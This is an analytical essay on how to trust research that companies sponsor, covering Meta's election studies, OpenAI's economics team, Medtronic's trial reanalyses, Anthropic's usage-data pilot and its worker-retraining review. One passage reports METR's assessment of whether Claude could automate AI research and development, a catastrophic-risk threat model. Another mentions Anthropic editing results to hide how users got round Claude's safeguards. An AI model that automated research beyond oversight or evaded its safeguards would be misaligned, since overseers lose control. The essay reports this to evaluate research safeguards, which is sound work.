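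Michael Wagner, a communications professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the whole process as an outsider, attended the project's meetings, and wrote a commentary for *Science*. In Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, the interviewer quotes him calling the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking". Meta mostly kept its promises, according to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape political views*.

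Wagner still thought the project was a poor model for future work. He wrote that the research was independent, but that it was "independence by permission". Meta could have refused any design, and it can refuse the next project. An academic who hopes to be invited back has a reason to propose designs that Meta will accept, even if Meta never rejects one.

Wagner also noticed that Meta's researchers expected the experiments on users' feeds to show no large effects and pushed to finish those papers first. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters*, he says one could read this as an attempt to make the first headlines reassuring while governments were considering regulation. The order could also have an innocent explanation, since teams often finish the simplest papers first. Either way, a review written that summer would have included the early papers and missed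 any that came later.

A bigger problem emerged after publication. During the study, Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced the amount of harmful content on its platforms. The published papers didn't mention these measures, so the journals' editors and referees could not take them into account. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the measures to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution.

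The measures could change what an experiment appears to show. Suppose that Facebook's usual feed and a chronological feed both normally contain ten misleading posts per hundred, and that temporary measures cut the number in the usual feed to six. Researchers who compared the two feeds while the measures were in place would conclude that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misleading posts, but that would not be true during the rest of the year.

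Bak-Coleman's team treats the measures as a departure from the preregistered plan. That seems a little harsh, since Meta could hardly have left harmful content alone before an election for the sake of an experiment. The failure was in not disclosing the measures. The academic authors should have reported them if they knew, but if they hadn't been told, their control of the text could not help.

Social Science One had already exposed this weakness. Researchers waited almost two years for its data. After they had published several papers, it emerged that the dataset was missing nearly half of the users whose political preferences Meta had identified. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that the error was deliberate. But the researchers had nothing to check the data against, so they could not have caught the error even with complete freedom over methods and publication.

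Bak-Coleman and colleagues call some of these projects "performative collaboration", meaning that the company mainly wants something other than good research, such as better press coverage. They suggest that academics ask before joining whether the company will see the results first and whether it can drop the project if it dislikes them. They also suggest asking who prepares the data, how errors would be found, and what the academics can share with critics. The answers are usually in the contract, as they are for outside users of Anthropic's data, but readers of the paper seldom see that contract.

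### When the employer decides what to publish

AI companies write many of their economic papers with no outside author. In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. Its four anonymous sources said this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the company's economic research team. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* carries the report and names one of them as Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

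OpenAI disputes this and says it has only widened the team's scope. It told WIRED that the team's rigorous analysis covers both the benefits of AI and the disruption it may cause. According to an internal memo quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits*, OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes and "build the solutions" because it is both a research institution and the leading company putting AI into the world.

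That position is reasonable for a company but awkward as a rule for a research team. An economist may find that AI is reducing the hiring of young workers long before anyone knows what to do about it. If the team can't publish a finding without a solution, bad news will take longer to appear than good news.

A mild reluctance to publish worrying findings is enough to mislead outsiders. Suppose a company's economists complete ten accurate studies, five reassuring and five worrying, and managers release four of the reassuring ones and two of the worrying ones. Two-thirds of the published studies are then reassuring, although only half of the completed studies were. An outside reviewer who included every published study would reproduce the slant. Resignations can make the slant worse, because the economists most determined to publish unwelcome findings are the most likely to leave.

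WIRED's sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. To confirm or refute their claims, outsiders would need a list of the studies OpenAI's economists started and what happened to each. OpenAI has since funded outside researchers and invited them to challenge its proposals. That is encouraging, but it does not show what happens to its own staff's work.

Other disputes suggest that a company can stop research before there is anything to publish. Four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their claim that the company hid research on risks to children, including children who use its virtual reality headsets. They said Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data and that the company had deleted evidence of harm. Meta said any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

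Outside coauthors can make it harder for a company to block a paper. In 2020 Google asked Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its work on AI ethics, to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models. She refused and lost her job, although Google said she had resigned. The paper appeared anyway in 2021. Its first author, Emily Bender, was a professor at the University of Washington, so Google could not order her to withdraw it.

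Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose laws that would require technology companies to release internal research after a fixed period. They acknowledge that such laws might discourage companies from doing the research. A weaker law could require companies to disclose which experiments they had run, but not the results. An economist could then at least ask why a study of layoffs, for example, had never been published.

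### Outside reviewers who publish

A company can also leave outside reviewers off the author list and let them publish their own assessment, as Anthropic did with its February 2026 Risk Report. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed a section on whether Anthropic's models could automate research and development. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from such automation by Claude Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model was very low.

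METR had access to both the report and non-public material, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model inside the company. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. METR's own earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, it said Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could fully automate the work.

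METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but it was persuaded by its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated an important field after its release.

METR's review told readers that the conclusion was probably right but the case for it was poor. A coauthor would have struggled to say both. Authors normally sign one text, and readers of a joint paper would have seen the conclusion that everyone accepted, with the argument repaired or the weak survey quietly dropped. Separating the two judgments is useful for evidence reviews, where the main fault that medical researchers have measured is a conclusion stronger than its evidence supports.

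METR published two versions of its review. The original, which METR recommends to readers, assesses the report as Anthropic first supplied it, and the updated one allows for changes that Anthropic was expected to make. An appendix explains how the review worked and how the versions differ. METR promised to update the review again if Anthropic's public revision changed METR's opinion. Readers can therefore see which criticisms the company responded to, whereas journal referees usually send their objections privately and readers see only the corrected paper.

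The arrangement has limits. Anthropic decided which non-public material to share, and METR assessed only one section. METR also has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, since it needs their cooperation to test models before release, though its blunt verdict suggests this did not soften the review much. METR reviewed a finished argument, whereas a coauthor can object to the question before the work begins. And an outside reviewer has nothing to review if the company never writes the report.

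For a review of retraining or wage insurance, an economist would do METR's job, with access to the full list of studies, the spreadsheet of extracted numbers and any earlier drafts. The economist would need the right to publish an unfavourable verdict on the day the company publishes its review, because a critique published three months later will miss most of the news coverage. Questions about access and publication rights also apply to the economist David Roodman's part in Anthropic's retraining review.

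## Sharing data and allowing reanalysis

A company chooses its outside reviewers, as Anthropic chose METR. If it instead publishes the material behind a review, anyone can try to reanalyze the data, including critics the company would not invite.

How much a company can publish depends on what it studied. A review of published studies contains nothing private, so the reviewers can post their search terms, the studies they rejected, the numbers they extracted and the code that combined them, with little work beyond tidying files they already have. The search record may be the most useful item. Researchers have most often attributed disagreements between teams reviewing the same question to differences in their searches, according to Low, Ross and colleagues (2017) in *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials of recombinant human bone*.

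Publishing private chatbot conversations would expose the users, so outsiders who want to check an analysis of those conversations depend on whatever access the company grants.

### Medtronic's bone protein

Drug and device companies also hold private patient records, and one of them, Medtronic, let outsiders reanalyse a whole set of trials of its product rhBMP-2. This protein makes bone grow, and surgeons use it to fuse bones in the spine in place of a graft from the patient's own hip. Medtronic sponsored most of the trials. In *Under-reported complications related to BMP use in spine surgery*, Aspenberg (2011) recounted that reports of 13 industry-sponsored trials, with 780 patients in all, mentioned no complications caused by the product. But the US regulator's databases and independent case reports contained cases of bone loss and of swelling that blocked the airway. Aspenberg thought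 several of the trial reports were deliberately deceitful.

In August 2011, after this controversy, Medtronic agreed to hand its data to the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) project. It also provided $2.5 million for two independent reviews, according to the trade publication RYOrtho. Yale gave teams at the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University the same questions and records. The records covered 17 trials and 2,091 patients and included the company's internal reports. The teams did not know each other's methods or findings until both had published, and they could question Medtronic only through Yale. However, a Medtronic representative commented on the drafts, as did Yale's own reviewers.

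The table shows how patients who received the protein fared compared with patients in the control groups, as risk ratios with 95% confidence intervals.

| | York team | Oregon team |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping of trials | All types of surgery together | Each type separately, except for cancer |
| Successful fusion after 24 months | 1.14 (1.03–1.25) | Surgery from the front: 1.05 (0.88–1.24). From the back: 1.16 (0.96–1.41) |
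| Cancer within 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98–6.00) |
| Cancer within 48 months | 1.98 (0.86–4.54) | 1.82 (0.84–3.95) |
| Conclusion on benefits | More fusion, but too little pain relief to matter | No proven advantage over a bone graft |

The two teams disagree about fusion less than their conclusions suggest. Oregon's estimate for surgery from the back is slightly higher than York's overall figure, but Oregon split about 1,050 patients into two groups, which widened the confidence intervals enough that neither result was statistically significant. Both methods are defensible, but a surgeon who read only one review would not have known how much the answer depended on whether the patients were split. The Oregon team also warned that the cancer cases were too varied for a firm interpretation of the 24-month cancer finding.

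*Reporting of industry funded study outcome data*, by York's Rodgers, Brown and colleagues, also compared the patient records, Medtronic's internal reports and the journal articles. The patient records barely changed the findings on how well the product worked, according to the University of York (2013). But the articles reported side effects so sparsely and inconsistently that nobody could have judged the product's safety from them. The Oregon team was harsher, concluding that the early articles had misrepresented the benefits as well as the harms.

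So a careful, independent reviewer who used only the published articles would probably have got the benefits about right but could not have assessed the dangers. None of the checks described so far would have helped, because the missing numbers were in Medtronic's files. Sharing the data could not recover side effects that nobody had recorded, and the Oregon team thought the trials had been poor at detecting harms in the first place. Low's paper, which calls the importance of the differences between the two reviews debatable, was written by people who ran the Yale project and members of both review teams.

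### What other reanalyses have found

Medtronic's release was unusually complete. *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* (2014) searched a large medical database for published reanalyses of patient-level data from randomised trials and found only 37. Thirteen (35%) reached a different conclusion from the original article about which patients doctors should treat, or how many. Nine of the 13 favoured treating more patients and one favoured treating fewer, which suggests that reanalysts did not mostly find exaggerated benefits.

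The 35% figure is a poor estimate of how many trials are wrong. Reanalyses that confirm the original are harder to publish, so surprising ones are probably over-represented. Only five of the 37 reanalyses were by entirely independent authors, so the lean towards more treatment may partly reflect researchers returning to their own data to look for further uses of a treatment.

A more systematic attempt found fewer problems. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* set out to reproduce 62 trials that European regulators had considered when assessing drugs. The researchers obtained data for ten, and the main conclusions of all ten held up. They found one case of spin, in a trial of the antidepressant esketamine. The trial's plan allowed a test of the lower dose only if the higher dose worked. The higher dose failed, but the article reported the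 lower-dose result anyway. The other 52 trials may not have done as well, since companies and researchers may be more willing to share data when they are confident of the result.

Studies of existing records seem to hold up less well under reanalysis than trials do. *Assessing the reproducibility of American College of Surgeons National Surgical Quality Improvement* reanalysed 11 studies that had used a shared database of operations, and the conclusions of seven changed. Of 268 odds ratios, 34 switched between harmful and protective. Researchers who use such a database must decide which patients to include and what to adjust for, and small differences in these decisions add up. Researchers using an AI company's usage records must make at least as many decisions, so these 11 studies are probably a better guide to research on those records than the drug trials are.

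A reanalysis also depends on its analysts' choices. In PACE, a trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, patients did better with talking therapy or gradually increasing exercise. Critics reanalysed the data using the trial's preliminary plan and reported no effect. In *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, the trial's researchers replied that the critics had left out a whole treatment group and overcorrected for multiple tests, multiplying each p-value by five or six when two would have been right. A p-value of 0.02 becomes 0.04 when doubled, which still counts as significant, but 0.12 when multiplied by six, which does not. The trial's researchers were defending their own work, and they had changed their scoring method after the preliminary plan. But because both sides had the data, they could argue about specific calculations.

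### Few people use shared data

*Data sharing and reuse in clinical research* reports that only 15.7% of more than 3,000 datasets in several clinical trial repositories had been requested. Only 18.6% of requests at one repository led to a publication, compared with 16.8% at Yale's and 6.5% at a third. The share was higher at an American government repository, where 30% of the 370 requests made between 2000 and 2016 led to at least one publication (*Data sharing in clinical trials*). Some requests may be too recent to have led to a paper.

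Promises to share data are even weaker. The *Annals of Internal Medicine*, a leading journal, has encouraged authors to share data since 2007. *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing* reports that, over the next decade, authors' stated intention to share was not associated with published reuse of their data. Some authors are hard to contact or lack the time to prepare the files. Formal arrangements also leave some data unavailable. By August 2018, researchers had asked Yale about more than 200 Johnson & Johnson trials, and the company could make 124 available (*Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*). The trials it held back included some that had finished less than 18 months earlier. A similar delay would make most AI usage data obsolete.

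A company that posts a spreadsheet with its review therefore can't assume that anyone has checked it. Reviewers may still be more careful if they know someone could check their work, though none of these figures measure that. Medtronic got two full reanalyses because it paid for them. Redoing a review of published studies would cost far less, since the extracted numbers fit in one file and raise no privacy concerns.

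### Anthropic's pilot, step by step

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study how people use Claude. It believes this was the first time that external researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. The tool they used, Anthropic Insights, has Claude read the conversations and shows people only grouped answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) sets out the procedure:

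1. In February Anthropic began working with a Stanford lab that studies language technology, an Oxford lab that studies how people process information, and METR. It chose them for expertise it lacked, and because it already knew them and trusted them to cope with a rough first attempt.
2. Each group wrote a fixed list of questions for Claude to answer about every conversation, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user. Anthropic's researchers helped with the technical side.
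3. Anthropic tried out the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that the groups could read for themselves. The groups then had a final chance to revise.
4. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the questions on about 250,000 conversations per group from April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied chats on Claude.ai, and METR studied sessions with the coding agent Claude Code.
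5. The tool grouped similar answers, Claude described each group in words, and the tool dropped groups with too few users or conversations. Anthropic staff read every remaining description before passing the results on.
6. The researchers had about 60 days to analyse the descriptions and counts. Anthropic reviewed their first write-ups and then published the same grouped data for anyone to use.

The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. They also explicitly allowed the researchers to publish findings inconvenient for the company. Accuracy is the easiest of the four grounds to stretch, because a company could call an interpretation it disliked inaccurate. Anthropic says it asked only for corrections to descriptions of how its tool works. The survey by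 Barrios's team on how a sponsor's right to review results affects trust did not test a right this narrow.

The first findings are mixed for Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) reports that, in Stanford's study, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning those that affect others or are hard to undo, in over half of conversations, more than earlier research suggested. These tasks were often legal or financial. More favorably for the company, METR's preliminary results suggest that newer models save coders more time. METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, then compared that estimate with the time the task actually took. Claude's estimates correlated with known times from an earlier study of developers, but the correlation would be just as high if Claude doubled every estimate, which would make the time saved look much too large.

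### What the outsiders could not check

Anthropic acknowledges the tool's main weakness, which is that its results depend on how a question is worded. A poor question can put conversations into misleading categories, and these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's staff deal with this by rewording their questions many times over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't, because each new dataset would have needed another privacy review. The practice run on WildChat conversations helped only partly, because those conversations are more casual and creative than Claude's, and some questions that worked on them failed on the real data.

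Anthropic removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions. Anthropic may well have been right, but Oxford could not check because it could not read the conversations. Anthropic also removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the other groups of answers in each study, mostly to hide how people had got round Claude's safeguards, and told the researchers why each time. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team had the final say over what data to share.

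The appendix also warns that Claude, when asked to find a problem in every conversation, will find one, however small. Its summaries can turn ordinary legal guidance into "uncredentialed legal advice", partly because the tool's instructions favour descriptions that state harmful behaviour clearly. Anthropic therefore strongly advises against using these descriptions to estimate how common harms are. The advice is sensible for a tool built to flag too much rather than too little, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders can't test how much the tool exaggerates harms.

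Anthropic's earlier accuracy check found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group. The check covered only the topics of conversations, not the judgements about users' feelings or Claude's behaviour that Oxford studied, and Anthropic says nobody should cite the figure for those judgements. Anyone can recalculate the percentages from the published data, but outsiders cannot check whether Claude labelled the conversations correctly.

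Sharing more detailed data makes it harder to protect users' privacy. Anthropic gave a privacy team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results. The team identified nobody, though it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which will protect users better but hide more of the rare uses that researchers studying harm might be looking for.

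The sample matters more for research on jobs because it included only people on individual plans, leaving out business customers and developers who build products on Claude. A firm that replaced its customer service staff with software built on Claude would not appear in it. Google's usage study also left out its enterprise products.

METR's project also overlapped with Anthropic's research on coding agents, so it could have served as an independent second analysis, like the York and Oregon reviews. Anthropic put METR in touch with its economists, and says that this improved both teams' work. It probably did, but it also makes any agreement between their findings weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

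### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange offers outside economists more money and, on paper, less freedom to publish. In its June request for proposals, OpenAI (2026) promises each project $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access to approved data under a non-disclosure agreement. It will not share conversations under any circumstances. Researchers keep their independence in design and analysis and must do the hands-on work themselves, so some may work more directly with the data than Anthropic's partners did.

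Before publishing, researchers must go through an "agreed OpenAI review path", which OpenAI says will ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". "Appropriate context" is the vaguest of these. An economist who finds that firms using ChatGPT hire fewer graduates could be asked to add that total employment is stable, and it isn't clear what would happen if the economist refused. OpenAI's request does not include a promise like Anthropic's that researchers may publish inconvenient findings. Its terms were preliminary, though, and the signed agreements may be clearer or more generous.

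The suggested topics are broad and include some that could embarrass OpenAI, such as job displacement, market concentration and dependence on platforms. OpenAI gives priority to researchers who have published on their topic or have unique data of their own. This is a reasonable way to get good research quickly, but it favours established researchers, as social media companies have done. OpenAI's page on its collaborators lists 14 individuals or teams in the first cohort, from universities including Chicago, Berkeley and Columbia, but no finished papers.

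### A legal right to data

A company that shares data voluntarily can stop whenever it likes. Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online* that X withdrew free access for academic researchers in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow posts on its platforms, in 2024. The European Union has gone furthest towards giving researchers a legal right to data. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, they can apply for internal data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

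The regulator in the country where the company is based decides on the application, normally within 80 working days, according to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025). Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. A company can ask the regulator to change a request, but commercial objections do not automatically justify refusing it.

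The data can be much more revealing than anything in the voluntary schemes. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples that include what individual users saw, which Meta left out of its project on teenagers, and the results of pre-launch tests of new features. Regulators can protect privacy by having researchers work in a secure system that the data never leave. They could then read a sample of records and check how software had labelled them, which Anthropic's partners could not do.

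Applications for data access opened in October 2025. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that by May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests but none had obtained any data. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch applied early because it wants to know whether Google's AI-written search summaries are taking readers away from news sites. By September, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) described the group as already using its access.

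The law now applies directly to OpenAI. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first AI chatbot to be classified this way (Hajdari 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). From January 2027, researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI. The classification is based on ChatGPT's search function, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think it is unresolved whether ordinary chats are covered. Searches are hard to separate from ordinary chats because ChatGPT decides for itself when to search the web (Olaizola Rosenblat 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*).

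The larger obstacle for research on AI and work is that researchers can use the law only to study "systemic risks". The Commission lists these as illegal content and damage to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children and people's well-being. Unemployment is not on the list. An economist might get data on whether a chatbot discriminates against job applicants, but would probably still need OpenAI's permission to study whether it reduces the number of jobs.

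## Anthropic's review of worker retraining, checked step by step

Anthropic's 122-page review of worker retraining, released on 12 August 2026, draws on published trials, so an outsider could in principle retrace all of it. Its coauthors are Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at Anthropic, and David Roodman, whom Anthropic describes as an independent researcher.

According to Anthropic, Roodman and Massenkoff combined 56 randomised US studies in a new meta-analysis and added experimental evidence from Europe. On average, offering someone a training slot raised their chance of having a job by two to three percentage points and their earnings by about $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. A few "sector programs", which work with employers in a growing industry and place people directly into its jobs, did several times better, but attempts to copy them have often failed. Roodman and Massenkoff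 concluded that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced large numbers of workers.

### The question

Anthropic says it chose to review retraining because it is the most popular policy for softening AI's effect on jobs. Fain (2026) agrees in *No-Regrets Bets*, an article for the education news site Work Shift, that economists, AI experts and the public all favour it. If governments are likely to spend money on a remedy, somebody should check whether it works, so the choice is hard to call self-serving.

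A review of retraining tends to rest on the assumption that displaced workers lack skills. Fain's article also covers a paper by Rachel Lipson, a policy adviser in the Biden administration, who describes other possible problems. Workers and employers may fail to find each other, there may be too few entry-level jobs, or young workers may cost more than employers expect them to produce. Lipson warns that training alone cannot make up for a fall in entry-level hiring caused by AI.

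Roodman and Massenkoff also defined retraining narrowly. Work Shift reports that they analysed stand-alone job-training programmes and left out apprenticeships, community colleges and vocational tracks in high schools. Most people in the trials were young or on low incomes. Training lasted about six months on average and prepared them for jobs such as nursing aide, IT support technician or welder.

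Many laid-off Americans retrain at public colleges, which the review left out. Leung and Pei (2023) studied unemployed workers in Ohio, where nearly 88,000 people enrolled at public colleges after a layoff, compared with 27,000 who trained through the main federal programme of the time. Those who went back to college earned about 6% more after three to four years than similar workers who did not. For someone on $30,000, that is $1,800 a year, well above the average in Anthropic's review. The comparison is weaker than a randomised trial because people who go back to college may be more driven than those who don't.

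Apprenticeships look promising too. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, analysed more than 23 million records from the federal training system and found the highest success rates in employer-led programmes, notably apprenticeships. Their study is no more independent of the AI industry than Anthropic's review. Google DeepMind lists the study among its publications, and Jacobs now works at DeepMind, according to Windfall Trust's *AI & the Retraining Challenge*.

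So the verdict applies to existing stand-alone programmes, and readers should not stretch it to every kind of retraining.

A narrow scope is weak evidence of a sponsor's influence. The What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth's *Evidence Review* (2016), a publicly funded British review of adult training, also left out apprenticeships and higher education. But it was the first in a series, and a later review covered apprenticeships. Anthropic may also cover the omitted topics in other reviews, since it says it wants to understand the evidence behind each response in its policy framework.

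The most revealing topic for Anthropic to review next would be the pace of deployment. The company argued in *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) that if AI could replace human labour across most of the economy, retraining might fail to restore full employment and policymakers would have to consider how fast to roll AI out. Roodman and Massenkoff's review now provides evidence on retraining, but Anthropic has not published a comparable review of slower deployment.

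### The selection of studies

The meta-analysis includes only studies that assigned people to training at random. This is a good rule because people often sign up for training just after losing a job, when their earnings are unusually low and would partly recover anyway. Jacobs and Canedy think this recovery may explain many of the wage gains in the federal records.

The rule also probably lowers the average, because it excludes some recent studies without random assignment that are much more favourable. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million spells of federally supported training and found large gains even for people whose previous jobs were exposed to AI. Excluding this study would suit a sponsor who wanted retraining to look weak, but careful reviewers with no stake would often choose the same rule, so the choice is weak evidence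 of motive.

The case for the rule has weakened since the review came out. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, November 2026) used tax records covering all American adults from 1999 to 2025 to predict what trainees would have earned without training. Its estimates were checked against the results of 37 randomised trials. Their typical error was about as large as that of the trials themselves, and 60% smaller than that of earlier methods. A future review could use estimates like these to cover apprenticeships and community colleges.

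Roodman and Massenkoff did look beyond training trials in one place, when they discussed Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that offers training, income support and other help to people who lose work because of foreign trade. According to Work Shift, they called the evidence limited but thought the approach worth considering for people who demonstrably lose their jobs to AI. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026) reports that the programme failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for, although recent studies are more encouraging. This part of the review is closer to a narrative review than a meta-analysis, which is reasonable, but the same flexibility would have allowed them to discuss community colleges.

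Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's own models, recorded the features and results of each study. The Stochastic Parrot's *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026) counts 146 estimates from the 56 trials. The site is machine-run, so its figures are less reliable than the review's own.

A model that always recorded the largest of a study's figures would raise the average even if it copied every figure correctly. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Work Shift's article describes how people checked Claude's work. At 20 minutes each, a person could check all 146 estimates against the original studies in only about 49 hours. Finding no mistakes in a random 30 would suggest an error rate below about 10%.

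Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the method, because a respected review built on Claude's work is good publicity for Claude, whatever the review concludes about training.

### Why the published averages differ

Accounts of the review give different figures for its main result.

| | Anthropic | Work Shift | The Stochastic Parrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Up 2 to 3 points | Up about 2 points | Up 2.8 points in year two, 1.7 in years three to five |
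| Earnings | Up about $1,000 a year | Up $800 a year | Up $14,146 over a lifetime, discounted |
| Sector programmes | Gains several times larger | A few raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year | Up $60,319 over a lifetime, discounted |

The employment figures most likely differ because of timing. If the gain was 2.8 points in the second year and 1.7 points later, "two to three" describes the earlier result and "about 2" describes the later one or a rough average.

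Timing may explain the earnings gap as well, or the two figures may cover different programmes. If 53 ordinary trials found an average gain of $800 and three sector trials found $5,000, the average across all 56 would be about $1,025. A few sector trials could therefore explain the whole gap, but none of the accounts confirms this.

The gap affects whether training pays for itself. At a 3% annual discount rate, the cost of a $13,000 course takes about 17 years to recoup at $1,000 a year and about 23 years at $800. Trials seldom follow people that long, so the lifetime figures must rest largely on projections. If the employment gain, which fell after year two, keeps falling, those projections are too generous.

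The units also differ. Anthropic gives the gain for each person *offered* a slot, while Work Shift gives the cost per *participant*, and some people turn the offer down. If a fifth did, the cost per offer would be $10,400, which would take about 13 years to repay at $1,000 a year. A reader could make training look better or worse by choosing which gain and cost figures to pair.

### Do the conclusions fit the numbers?

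Work Shift quotes the review as finding that the gains from training "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate". The arithmetic supports this. If unemployment rose from 5% to 10%, the middle scenario in Anthropic's framework, about 8.5 million more people would be out of work in an American labour force of about 170 million. Retraining all of them would cost about $110 billion. If that raised their employment rate by two to three percentage points, between 170,000 and 255,000 more people would have jobs, and unemployment would fall from 10% to about 9.9%. An effect five times as large would lower unemployment by well under one point.

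Anthropic's statement that programmes roughly break even overall is plausible but less secure, because it depends on how long the gains last.

The review's conclusion about sector programmes seems to go further than the evidence supports. Roodman and Massenkoff single out three providers, Year Up, Project QUEST and Per Scholas, and write that such programmes "can contribute to a crash response to AI disruption". They also say that building relationships with employers can take years, that attempts to copy the programmes have often failed, and that the programmes do not suit skilled professionals, who may need years of retraining to recover their incomes. Each of these is a reason to doubt that the programmes could help in a crash response, particularly if AI mainly displaces office workers.

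Straight Talk on Evidence, a site that appraises trials, reports one of the best results: Year Up raised young adults' earnings by $7,011, or 40%, in the third year. The programme cost $28,200 per participant. But Year Up screens applicants carefully for motivation, and The Stochastic Parrot reports that Per Scholas and three other programmes accept only about one applicant in five.

Random assignment does not remove this limit, because researchers usually randomise only the people who have passed the screening. Suppose a programme accepts one applicant in five and raises the earnings of those it accepts by $7,000, while the other four would gain only the $1,000 typical of ordinary training. If it admitted everyone, the average gain would be $2,200. That is still better than ordinary training, but a government that budgeted on $7,000 would be expecting more than three times the actual gain.

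Attempts to copy programmes show the same problem. In WorkAdvance, a randomised test of sector training by four providers, the most experienced one, Per Scholas, produced large and consistent gains. Two newcomers had promising but less consistent results, and the fourth provider produced no gains. The Stochastic Parrot also mentions a failed attempt to reproduce an earlier programme, the Center for Employment Training, at 14 sites. Some of this may be luck, because the best few results out of 56 trials will include some that were partly flukes. Roodman and Massenkoff deserve credit for reporting the failures so prominently.

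### A recommendation Anthropic had already offered to fund

The review's central recommendation is to invest now in demonstrating, testing and expanding the most promising programmes. This would include rapidly expanding a leading programme for a specific group of workers and rigorously measuring the results. Anthropic's announcement says its Economic Futures Research Fund exists to pay for work on such questions.

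The proposed effort closely resembles the "fire drill" in the fund's July research agenda, so a critic could say that Anthropic chose its remedy in July, before it published the supporting evidence in August.

An innocent explanation is at least as likely. A review of this length takes months, so Massenkoff and Roodman had probably reached their main findings before the agenda came out, and the fund may have taken the idea from them. The dates alone cannot show which came first. A registered plan could have helped by recording what the team expected to recommend before it pooled the trials.

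The recommendation is not unusual. The Carnegie Endowment also advises governments to design and pilot training programmes, together with wage insurance, because the evidence on AI and jobs is so uncertain. Roodman and Massenkoff end with a similar argument, that even if AI does not disrupt the labour market, "we will not regret having learned how to best help workers adapt". They are probably right about the learning, but there would be cause for regret if legislators treated a trial of training as their response to AI and put off other measures. A trial that began in 2027 would not have data on third-year earnings, where Year Up's large gains appeared, until about 2030.

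### Which safeguards Anthropic used

Anthropic clearly used one safeguard, an outside coauthor. For the others, its announcement and the press coverage are silent.

| Safeguard | What is public |
|---|---|
| Registered plan | No mention of one |
| Outside coauthor | Roodman, whom Anthropic calls independent |
| Payment and control | No mention of a fee, or of who had the final say over the text |
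| Data and code | Anthropic's announcement offers the report, with no mention of the extracted numbers or code |
| Outside reviewers | No mention of any |

An omission from a short announcement is poor evidence that something wasn't done, and the 122-page document could include all of these details. But most readers will read only the announcement, which could have linked to a plan or a spreadsheet in one line.

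Roodman is a strong choice of coauthor because he is known for reanalysing other economists' studies, including influential work on microcredit, and has a reputation to protect. The term "independent researcher" means only that Anthropic does not employ him. It does not show whether the company paid him, whether he chose the inclusion rules, or whether he could have published the review over its objections.

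Industrial selection is possible here as well. Someone who has spent years finding weaknesses in optimistic studies is more likely than most to arrive at a modest average effect. Picking such a person would make sense whether a company wanted a cautious answer or a correct one.

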